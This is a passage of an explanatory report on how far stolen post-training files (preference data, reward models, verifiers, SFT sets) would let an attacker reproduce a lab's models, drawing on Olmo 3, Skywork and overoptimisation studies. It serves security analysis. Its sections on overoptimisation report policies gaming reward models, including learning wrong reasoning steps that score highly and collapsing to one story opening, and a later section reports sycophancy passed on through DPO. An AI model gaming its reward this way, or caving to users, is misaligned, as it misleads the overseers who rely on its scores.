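# Stolen reward models, verifiers and preference data: how much of a lab's post-training they would let an attacker reproduce

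## What post-training does and which files it leaves behind

Post-training is the second of the two main phases in building a large language model. In the first phase, pretraining, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or work through a long problem. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn the base model into a chatbot, a reasoning model or an agent that operates software.

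Most discussion of AI theft concerns the final weights, the large set of numerical parameters that the developer puts to use. Post-training also leaves other files on the developer's machines: example responses, records of which of two responses was better, programs that check answers, models that score answers, and simulated workplaces for agents to practise in. A thief who took these files without the weights would still have to train a model with them. How much of the developer's post-training the thief could reproduce depends on what each file does in training.

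Commercial labs publish little about their post-training, so open projects give the clearest view of the files it produces. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. The example below is the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. Pretraining took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and post-training took about nine more days. At $2 per GPU-hour, the whole run would have cost $2.75 million.

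### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. The training file is a list of prompts, each with a worked response. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This teaches the model the format of a good answer, and a reasoning model also learns to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers.

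Olmo 3's SFT file for the 32B model holds 2,253,916 examples. Its predecessor, OLMo 2, used 939,104 prompts at this stage, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Two existing reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of the new responses. The Olmo team then discarded many responses because their reasoning was incomplete, their text was repetitive, their code failed its tests, or they broke the prompt's instructions.

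The team ran experiments to find the proportions of the mix. They started from 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time, and trained a separate model on each combination. One instruction-following set raised the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered the score on a coding test from 35.4 to 25.0. Anyone who has the finished file has the result of these experiments without having to run them.

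The training settings list 45.2 billion tokens for this stage. At the usual rough figure of four bytes per token, the uncompressed text takes up about 180 gigabytes if that count covers one pass through the data, or 90 if it covers both. The stage produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of all the model's weights. Hugging Face, the site that hosts the Olmo files, lists the weights of the next stage's checkpoint at about 64.5 gigabytes. The other checkpoints are about the same size because they have the same number of parameters.

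### Preference training

The next file is a preference dataset, which contains prompts with two responses each and records which response is better. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on such pairs. DPO raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measuring both against the probabilities the model gave them at the start of the stage.

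The 32B model's preference dataset has 200,000 pairs, less than a tenth of the number of SFT examples. The team took every preferred response from Qwen3 32B, a capable open model, and every rejected response from Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny one, relying on the difference in size instead of judging each pair.

The contrast between preferred and rejected responses matters more than the quality of the preferred ones. Ettinger and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter development model that averaged 70.3 across ten benchmarks. Further training it to imitate only the preferred responses lowered the average to 64.5, while training on the same responses paired with bad ones raised it to 72.9. They suspect that the preferred responses were weaker than those the model had already seen in SFT, so it had nothing left to learn by imitating them but could still learn from the contrast. They tested only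 one model size and one pair of response-writers, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere, but it is clear enough that the same file can harm or improve a model depending on how it is used.

Many developers also use preference data to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses to a prompt. The scores are meant to predict which response people would prefer. Olmo 3 has no reward model, but developers who train one use it in the last stage, and it is another file an attacker could steal.

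### Reinforcement learning against verifiers and graders

In reinforcement learning (RL) the developer no longer supplies the responses. The model writes its own, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. People in the field call the model in this role the policy, because it amounts to a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The standard objective is

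$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and J(θ) is the quantity training is meant to maximize. D is the set of training prompts, x is one prompt from it, and y is a response to x sampled from the policy π_θ. The reward r(x, y) is the score of that response, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and responses, so the first term is the model's average score.

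The second term, weighted by β, penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over responses written by the current policy. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The penalty is meant to limit overoptimisation, where the model finds responses that score well on an imperfect measure while their real quality falls.

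Developers do not always keep the penalty. Ettinger and colleagues removed it from their RL stage, equivalent to setting β to zero, and report that this caused neither overoptimisation nor unstable training. But their DPO stage has its own β, which implicitly applies the same restraint.

The RL file for Olmo 3 Think contains 104,869 prompts, and each comes with whatever its checker needs:

- For mathematics, a program normalises the model's answer and compares it with a reference answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
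- For code, the system runs the response against a set of test cases.
- For precise instructions, small functions check each constraint in the prompt, and the response earns 1 only if it meets all of them.
- For general chat, a grader model (Qwen3 32B again, with written judging instructions) gives a score between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer to compare against.

The first three are verifiers, programs that check whether an answer is right. To train an agent that books flights or repairs software, a developer needs more than a prompt and a verifier, and builds an RL environment that combines tasks with simulated tools and a way of scoring the result. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes frontier RL as scaling up to an increasingly diverse set of these tasks and environments.

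The files that go into RL are small compared with the compute needed to use them. Olmo 3 had to generate new responses throughout this stage, and they averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The 32B run used 20 eight-GPU machines to generate text and only eight such machines to update the weights, yet the machines doing the updates still spent three quarters of their time waiting. The first version took about five days. The team then ran the same stage for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think, which cost roughly $226,000 at their own rate of $2 per GPU-hour. Scores were still rising when they stopped for lack of compute.

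| Stage | What goes in, besides the previous checkpoint | Size for Olmo 3 Think 32B | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with worked responses and reasoning traces | 2,253,916 examples | SFT checkpoint, about 64.5 GB |
| Preference training | Prompts with a better and a worse response | 200,000 pairs | DPO checkpoint, about 64.5 GB |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with answers, tests or constraints; verifiers; a grader model and its instructions | 104,869 prompts; a 32-billion-parameter grader | Final weights, about 64.5 GB |

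### How other pipelines differ

The order of post-training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several open models and notes that Apertus 1.5 goes through RL before preference training and finishes with a separate alignment stage.

Larger pipelines also leave more files behind. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter NVIDIA model whose developers trained more than ten specialist models alongside it, each strong in a single domain. They then merged the specialists' skills into the main model by on-policy distillation, in which the main model writes a response and a specialist provides a training signal for every token. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the same approach in a smaller model, with specialist teachers for video, visual tool use and alignment. A thief with access to such a pipeline would find the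 teachers' weights as well as the data. NVIDIA has also published the reward model for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

### What the attacker holds, and how to measure it

Suppose an attacker has some of these files, some computing power and a base model weaker than the developer's, but not the final weights. The attacker would have to run the post-training stages again on the weaker model, whereas someone with the final weights wouldn't need to train anything.

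Outsiders already reproduce parts of a lab's post-training legally, using open data. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers followed the Olmo 3 procedure on their own models, with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. They left the RL stage for future work.

It makes sense that they left out RL, since that stage needs the most supporting software around the data. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) comes with a public release of training prompts and scoring materials, and its appendix lists what anyone repeating the RL run would still need: the system for generating responses, the pipeline that computes rewards, the optimisation scripts, the configuration files and other utilities. An attacker would also lack know-how, which, unlike weights, generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artifact, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic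 Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026). The right settings also differ between base models. The Olmo team tried four learning rates for SFT and then blended two of the resulting checkpoints, and an attacker with a different base model would have to repeat that kind of search.

A simple measure of what a file is worth to such an attacker is the recovered share, the part of the gap to the developer's model that the file closes:

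$$R = \frac{S_{\mathrm{file}} - S_{\mathrm{start}}}{S_{\mathrm{dev}} - S_{\mathrm{start}}}$$

All three scores come from the same test. S_start is the score of the attacker's model before training with the stolen file, S_file is its score afterward, and S_dev is the score of the developer's finished model. A share of 1 means the attacker's model matches the developer's score, and 0 means the file did not improve the attacker's score.

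In a hypothetical case, the developer's model scores 80, the attacker's raw base model scores 20, and training with a stolen file brings the attacker to 70. The recovered share is (70 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 83 per cent. If the attacker could have reached 60 with public data alone, the share measured from that baseline is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 50 per cent. The second figure is the better guide to the harm done by the theft, because the first includes progress the attacker could have made without the stolen file.

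The share also changes with the task, as Olmo 3's scores show. Here the SFT checkpoint stands in for the attacker's starting model, the preference dataset for the stolen file, and Olmo 3.1 Think for the developer's finished model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the SFT checkpoint scores 66.2, training on the preference data raises that to 70.7, and the finished model scores 78.1, so the preference data recovers 38 per cent of the gap. On IFBench, a harder test of following instructions, the three scores are 37.0, 34.4 and 68.1, and the share is minus 8 per cent. On AlpacaEval, which rates chat responses, the starting and finished models both score 69.1, so the share is undefined, even though the preference data had raised the score to 78.6 in between. The share is also unreliable when the gap is small. Repeated runs of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, vary with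 a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a share computed over a gap of two or three points would be mostly noise.

The starting model also matters because training on a file helps only if the model has not already learned what the file contains. In the earlier experiment with Qwen3 responses, the Olmo development model began at an average of 70.3 on the ten benchmarks, where Qwen3 32B averages 83.2. Measured against Qwen3 32B, imitating its responses gave a recovered share of minus 45 per cent, and training on the pairs gave plus 20 per cent. A raw base model, which has seen few worked responses of any kind, might well have gained from both.

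Public recipes keep raising the level an attacker can start from. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon post-trained GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model whose developer released both the base model and its own post-trained version. The team put the base model through eight stages of post-training, built on public data and open-source components, with no new human annotation. Its model beat the developer's version on all but one of the reported benchmarks. It scored 65.6 against 50.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but only 86.7 against 86.5 on one mathematics competition. The exception was creative writing, where the developer's version scored 60.3 and Amazon's scored 53.0.

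The comparison makes the newcomers look somewhat better than they are, because their recipe could draw on a year of other people's progress. The developer's version dates from mid-2025, and many of the public datasets contain responses from other strong models. An attacker could draw on the same progress. Stolen post-training files would add little if the developer's methods were no better than the public ones. They would be more useful the further the developer's finished model was ahead of what a good public recipe could make of the attacker's base model.

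## Stolen preference datasets

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". The labels may come from paid annotators, users or another language model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built at the AI company Skywork whose records also give the type of task, how objective and how controversial the comparison is, the qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair.

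Reward models and DPO both start from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a predicted preference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, and r is the score. The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95 per cent chance.

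To train a reward model, the developer adjusts its weights to minimise this loss, averaged over the dataset D:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

A pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen responses relative to those of rejected ones.

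DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), needs no reward model. It relies on a fact about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For any reward r, the best possible policy is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Turned round, this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

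$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. DPO puts the model in training, π_θ, in place of the ideal policy π* and inserts the result into the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

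With β at 0.1, a predicted preference of 73 per cent requires the two log-ratios to differ by 10. If that difference came entirely from a chosen response of 500 tokens, it would average only 0.02 per token.

DPO lets an attacker train on a stolen dataset with little compute, because the model does not have to generate responses during training. But the model learns only from the responses in the dataset. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) advises against DPO when a dataset's responses cover little of the range of possible answers.

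### Moving the pairs to another model

The responses in a stolen dataset come from the developer's models, or from models the developer picked. They are off-policy for the attacker, meaning that a model other than the one being trained wrote them. The rejected responses may contain mistakes that the attacker's model never makes, and the chosen ones may be answers it would almost never write.

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this. They gave three models two rounds of DPO. Each round used either fixed pairs from UltraFeedback, an open dataset of other models' responses, or on-policy pairs, written by the model being trained. The same scoring model labelled both kinds. They compared the results by win rate, corrected for length, on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses.

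Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained thoroughly, rose from 24.6 to 27.7 when trained on the fixed pairs and to 34.0 when trained on its own pairs. After a first round on the fixed pairs, a second round on them added only 0.1 points, while switching to its own pairs added 12.8. Zephyr, which had been through SFT only, initially gained more from the fixed pairs, rising from 8.1 to 20.8, compared with 13.7 on its own pairs. In the second round, it also gained more from its own pairs. *InCo-DPO* (2025) similarly found that pairs from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct worked better than a lightly trained Mistral model's own pairs, but worse than own pairs for two thoroughly post-trained models.

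An attacker who has done some SFT on a base model is closer to Zephyr's position, so the first pass over stolen pairs could help a lot. Further passes would probably add little.

Whether on-policy or off-policy pairs work better also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on equal numbers of each. On-policy pairs gave a win rate 5.7 points higher on mathematics prompts and 7.0 higher on coding, but 2.9 lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on personal recommendations. An even mix beat both overall. An open reward model supplied all the labels, so the on-policy half of such a mix requires computing power but no annotators.

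A closer parallel to theft is training other companies' models on preference pairs that one developer assembled for its own model. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) did this with the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. The table shows their results averaged over the four tests run on all seven models, which cover instruction following, truthfulness and two kinds of mathematics.

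| Model trained on the OLMo 2 1B pairs | Average before | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B SFT (the intended model) | 38.8 | +4.8 |
| Qwen1.5 4B Chat | 32.8 | +4.4 |
| Aya 23 8B | 35.2 | +4.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 44.8 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B Instruct | 36.2 | +3.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 43.1 | +1.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 44.0 | +0.9 |

The six outside models gained 3.1 points on average, about two thirds of the intended model's gain. Their makers had already post-trained them, so they had less left to learn, and the true loss from using the dataset on a different model may be smaller. However, the dataset drew on responses from many models, and pairs that a developer sampled from its own current model might transfer less well to others.

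Preference pairs built from one model's answers sometimes fail to improve another model. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, saved the responses that a Qwen3 model wrote during reinforcement learning, paired correct answers with incorrect ones, and used the pairs to train five smaller models with DPO. This worked for most of them but left Gemma-2-2B at 4.3 per cent on a mathematics test, close to where it began. DPO failed in the models that gave the chosen answers the lowest probability. When both answers are very improbable, the first training steps can widen the gap between them so fast that the loss nearly vanishes before the model has learned to tell good answers from bad. A short round of SFT on the easiest problems before DPO brought Gemma to 17.1 per cent. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the same remedy for image-and-text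 pairs that another team had gathered for a different series of models.

The training settings can also be wrong for the new model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO on Olmo 3's preference pairs to train a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. Accuracy at first fell below that of the SFT checkpoint, although the same recipe caused no such drop in a dense model, which uses all its parts for every token. DPO helped only after the team switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the parts, a fix that a stolen file of preference pairs would not contain.

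### Dataset size and label quality

Training a reward model avoids part of this problem. The reward model learns from the off-policy pairs and then scores responses from the attacker's own model, so that model trains on its own output again. The result depends on the quality of the labels, and Liu and colleagues provide the best public evidence on that.

Skywork-Reward-V2 describes a project that gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In an early version of the project, training on 12 million extra pairs with their original labels failed to beat the first reward model, which was trained on a small, clean set. The team then had people check a core of fewer than 500,000 pairs under a written protocol. Language models labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide, and reward models filtered the rest. This left 26 million pairs. About 290,000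 of the curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

Curation worked better with human guidance. After eight rounds without it, reward models averaged about 74 on the team's benchmarks. They averaged 79 with human guidance, and 83 when the team also reversed the labels it had found to be wrong.

Liu and colleagues also used the finished reward model for reinforcement learning on other companies' models. This training raised an SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B from an average of 33.2 on four chat benchmarks to 40.9. Meta's own finished version scored 40.2, so the training recovered 110 per cent of Meta's gain over the SFT version. Training with an earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork reached 34.4, or 17 per cent of that gain. For Qwen2.5-7B, the recovered share was 110 per cent with the newer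 reward model and 80 per cent with the earlier one.

These figures suggest that good preference labels are probably very valuable for chat, but the benchmarks include little that a verifier could check. The reward model was built from Meta's finished Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so it already contained some of Meta's post-training.

### Pairs that need no annotator

Some preference data cost almost nothing to make, so a thief gains little by stealing them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if neither is better than what it already writes. The Olmo 3 team used this idea to build its preference pairs for reasoning.

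Geng and colleagues tested cheaper preference pairs on Tülu 3, an open model. Its developers had built the original pairs using responses from 70-billion-parameter models and about $10,000 worth of judging by GPT-4o. The replacement pairs used the same prompts but always preferred a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's response to a 1.5-billion-parameter one's. The original pairs raised the model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0, and the replacements raised it to 63.4. On these benchmarks, stealing the original pairs would have given an attacker no advantage over making the replacements.

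The team then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. But pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the student worse. During that training the probabilities of both responses fell, which the DPO loss permits as long as the rejected one's falls further. The researchers suspect that the student was unlearning good behaviour, since both responses were far better than its own. A frontier developer's late-stage pairs may well also consist of two excellent answers that differ only slightly. A weak model could gain little from training on them with DPO, or even get worse.

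Curci and colleagues dispute how far the cheap method goes. They kept the OLMo 2 1B prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a single larger and a single smaller model. Across five such pairings, the intended model's average changed by −0.1 points, against +4.8 with the original data. Their explanation is that each model has habits of style, so the trained model can learn to recognise the larger model instead of the better answer. If the chosen model uses some feature, such as bold type, in a share p_c of its responses and the rejected model in a share p_r, a guess based on that feature alone is right with probability

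$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the shares are 80 and 30 per cent, the guess is right 75 per cent of the time, and collecting more data from the same two models does not lower that figure. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier that used only 11 formatting features ranked chosen responses above rejected ones 83 per cent of the time for one pairing and 100 per cent for another.

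The two studies trained different models with different settings, and Curci and colleagues did not test the pairing that worked best for Geng and colleagues. Drawing responses from nine models helped three of the four models they tried it on, but the gains were well below those from the judged data. So a varied pool of carefully labeled responses seems to have some value that the cheapest substitute lacks, at least for small models.

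### What the file contains besides labels

Anyone who can query a finished model can collect its answers, but the rejected responses in a preference dataset are harder to get, since they record what the developer trained the model to avoid. A stolen dataset also reveals the mix of prompts. In Olmo 3's reasoning pairs, about a third of the prompts concern chat and precise instructions, 12 per cent coding, 10 per cent mathematics and 6 per cent safety. Ettinger and colleagues chose this mix by experiment and also varied the size of the dataset, because training on too many pairs made the model worse. Competitors could use the same proportions from a commercial developer's dataset to see where it was spending its effort.

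Annotator instructions may be worth more to an attacker than the stolen data itself. Liu and colleagues had the same people label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then used the data to train a reward model. Its average score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also saw notes on each pair, and by 3.2 when they followed the full protocol and could use search engines and other AI models. Stolen labels would already reflect the protocol used to make them, but the instructions would also let an attacker label new pairs the same way, including pairs from the attacker's own model.

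Preference data can also pass on faults that nobody would find by reading it, so a thief who trained on it would inherit them along with the skills. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how often a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back. DPO raised the rate for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter chat model from 12 to 32 per cent, although only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact and none showed the model giving in wrongly. The trait came from the models that wrote the responses. Qwen3 32B, which wrote many of the chosen responses, gives in 22.5 times as often as the model that wrote the matching rejected ones. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs cut the trained model's rate to 0.6 per cent. The Olmo data also more than doubled the rate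 in Tülu 3, which has a different base model. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples from the Olmo data had little effect.

The responses in a stolen preference dataset lose value faster than the prompts. Olmo 3's preference pairs, from late 2025, reuse 32,778 prompts from UltraFeedback, which dates from 2023, and 19,660 from a 2021 collection, all with new responses. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback pairs written by models weaker than Llama 3. Training it to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. A dataset a few model generations old may still be useful for training on the contrast between responses, but its responses are poor examples to imitate.

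### Open data against expert data

For general chat, there is a strong case that open preference data already provide most of what an attacker would gain from a stolen dataset. The cheap pairs matched Tülu 3's, and Skywork's reward model, built from public pairs, improved two open models beyond their makers' own versions. Capable language models can also do much of the labelling. In 2025, Liu and colleagues combined the verdicts of all the language models they had used as annotators. The combined verdicts averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, against 85.7 for their 8-billion-parameter reward model. The models available as judges have improved a great deal since then.

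Private expert data would add value where such judges get labels wrong. The combined judges did better than the reward model at picking the correct answer (89.6 against 83.4) but slightly worse at predicting which response people liked (75.7 against 77.3). Existing open datasets are also mediocre. A reward model trained on all of them averaged 68.9, while one trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4. Amazon's public recipe for GLM-4.5-Air fell short only in creative writing, which has no right answer to check. This is consistent with private preference data mattering most for taste, but one benchmark is weak evidence.

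None of these experiments used a frontier developer's private comparisons by doctors, lawyers or senior engineers, so nobody outside the labs can say how much those add. They probably add most where a non-expert or a public model would struggle to notice a mistake, and less as public models improve. The valuable data may also take up little storage. Half a million expert comparisons at roughly 5 kilobytes each would total 2.5 gigabytes, about one twenty-fifth the size of Olmo 3's 32B weights.

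## Stolen reward models

An attacker who steals a finished reward model, rather than the preference dataset behind it, doesn't have to annotate data or train the model. But the developer's judgements are encoded in the model's weights, which nobody can read to find out which comparisons it was trained on or where its scores go wrong.

### Best-of-n, filtering and reinforcement learning

The simplest use of a stolen reward model is best-of-n sampling. The attacker's model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The model's weights stay the same, but every answer takes n times as much compute to generate.

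Choosing the best response changes how often each response appears, so best-of-n acts as a new policy. Suppose that no two responses get the same score, and let F be the share of the model's usual responses that a given response beats. Best-of-n makes that response nF^(n−1) times as likely to reach the user. The KL divergence from the original model is the logarithm of this factor, averaged over the winning responses. Among winners, log F averages −1/n, which leads to

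$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16 the bound is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). For n = 1,000 it is only about 5.9 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the expression as an upper bound. The true divergence is smaller if the model often repeats itself, because choosing between identical responses changes nothing. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes closer estimates, based on how likely the original model was to write the chosen response. However large n is, best-of-n can only pick from responses the attacker's model can already write.

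Filtering makes the same kind of selection before training instead of every time the model is used. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and the attacker fine-tunes it on the ones the reward model scores highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 among the models whose developers did this. The attacker can also use the reward model to choose a best and a worst response, making new on-policy preference pairs that suit a thoroughly post-trained model better than stolen pairs do.

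The score can also serve as the reward r(x, y) in reinforcement learning (RL). Each update starts from the model the last one produced, so the policy can gradually learn to write responses it would almost never have written at the start. RL therefore offers the attacker the most, but it also needs the most computing power.

Developers mainly use reward models in RL for tasks with no easy way to check the answer. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rule-based verifiers and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, and a reward model for the rest. The company's earlier model, R1, learned mathematics and coding without a reward model for the individual steps of its reasoning. One reason to avoid such a reward model, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that a policy can learn to write wrong steps that it scores highly.

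### Overoptimisation

Anyone who optimises too hard for a reward model's score ends up selecting for the model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's responses.

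The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold score, α governs the early gain, and β governs how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. α and β differ between the two methods. Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under RL, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. The team chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed it in a run with up to 60,000.

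The small reward model's score kept rising after the gold score had started to fall, so an attacker who watched only the stolen model's score would miss the gold score's peak. A developer can pay annotators to compare the policy's latest responses, and an attacker would have to do the same or rely on a public model as a second judge.

Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. If this holds for current models, an attacker with a weak model would gain more from a given reward model than the developer would, and would not overoptimise any sooner.

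Overoptimization also occurs if an attacker trains directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for RL also fitted the results of DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but no simple formula described by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified case in which the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution:

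$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here Δ is the average gain in true reward, σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so a developer with few comparisons gains nothing by letting the policy move further.

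The team tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula's shape explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. The limit grows very slowly with more data. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the limit by 21 per cent if p is 1, and by 37 per cent if p is 0.01. A reward model trained on a lab's very large private dataset may therefore be only moderately better than one trained on a smaller public set, if the labels are equally good. Skywork's experience with 12 million uncurated pairs suggests that label quality often differs between datasets.

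The newest evidence concerns generative reward models, language models that write out a verdict instead of returning a number. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied them in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit users' votes on stories, then trained smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the gold judge's verdicts. They used the smaller judges to train story-writing models by online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to label.

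Policies still improved more when the judge was larger than the policy. With judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold rating of 1,488 with a 4-billion judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion one. These are Elo ratings, so the 231-point gap means the policy trained with the larger judge would win almost four in five comparisons against the other. A stolen reward model much bigger than the attacker's own model could therefore be useful, if the attacker can afford to run it.

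Raychev and colleagues also report a run that went on too long. A 4-billion-parameter policy, trained against a specially trained judge that reasoned before its verdict, reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501. By the same step, a policy trained against the ordinary version of that judge, without the special training, was at 542. Training for too long against the better reward model therefore gave a worse result than using the free one. Policies could also lose variety while earning high ratings. In one of the more successful runs, 94 per cent of the stories at the peak began with the same line.

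### Why a reward model fits its own developer's policy

A developer trains its reward model to judge one policy, and the reward model's scores are most reliable on responses like those it was trained on. *Llama 2* (2023) says Meta wanted the reward model to learn which of Llama 2-Chat's own responses people prefer, not those of any model. Meta also started the reward model from checkpoints of the chat model so that it would have the chat model's knowledge.

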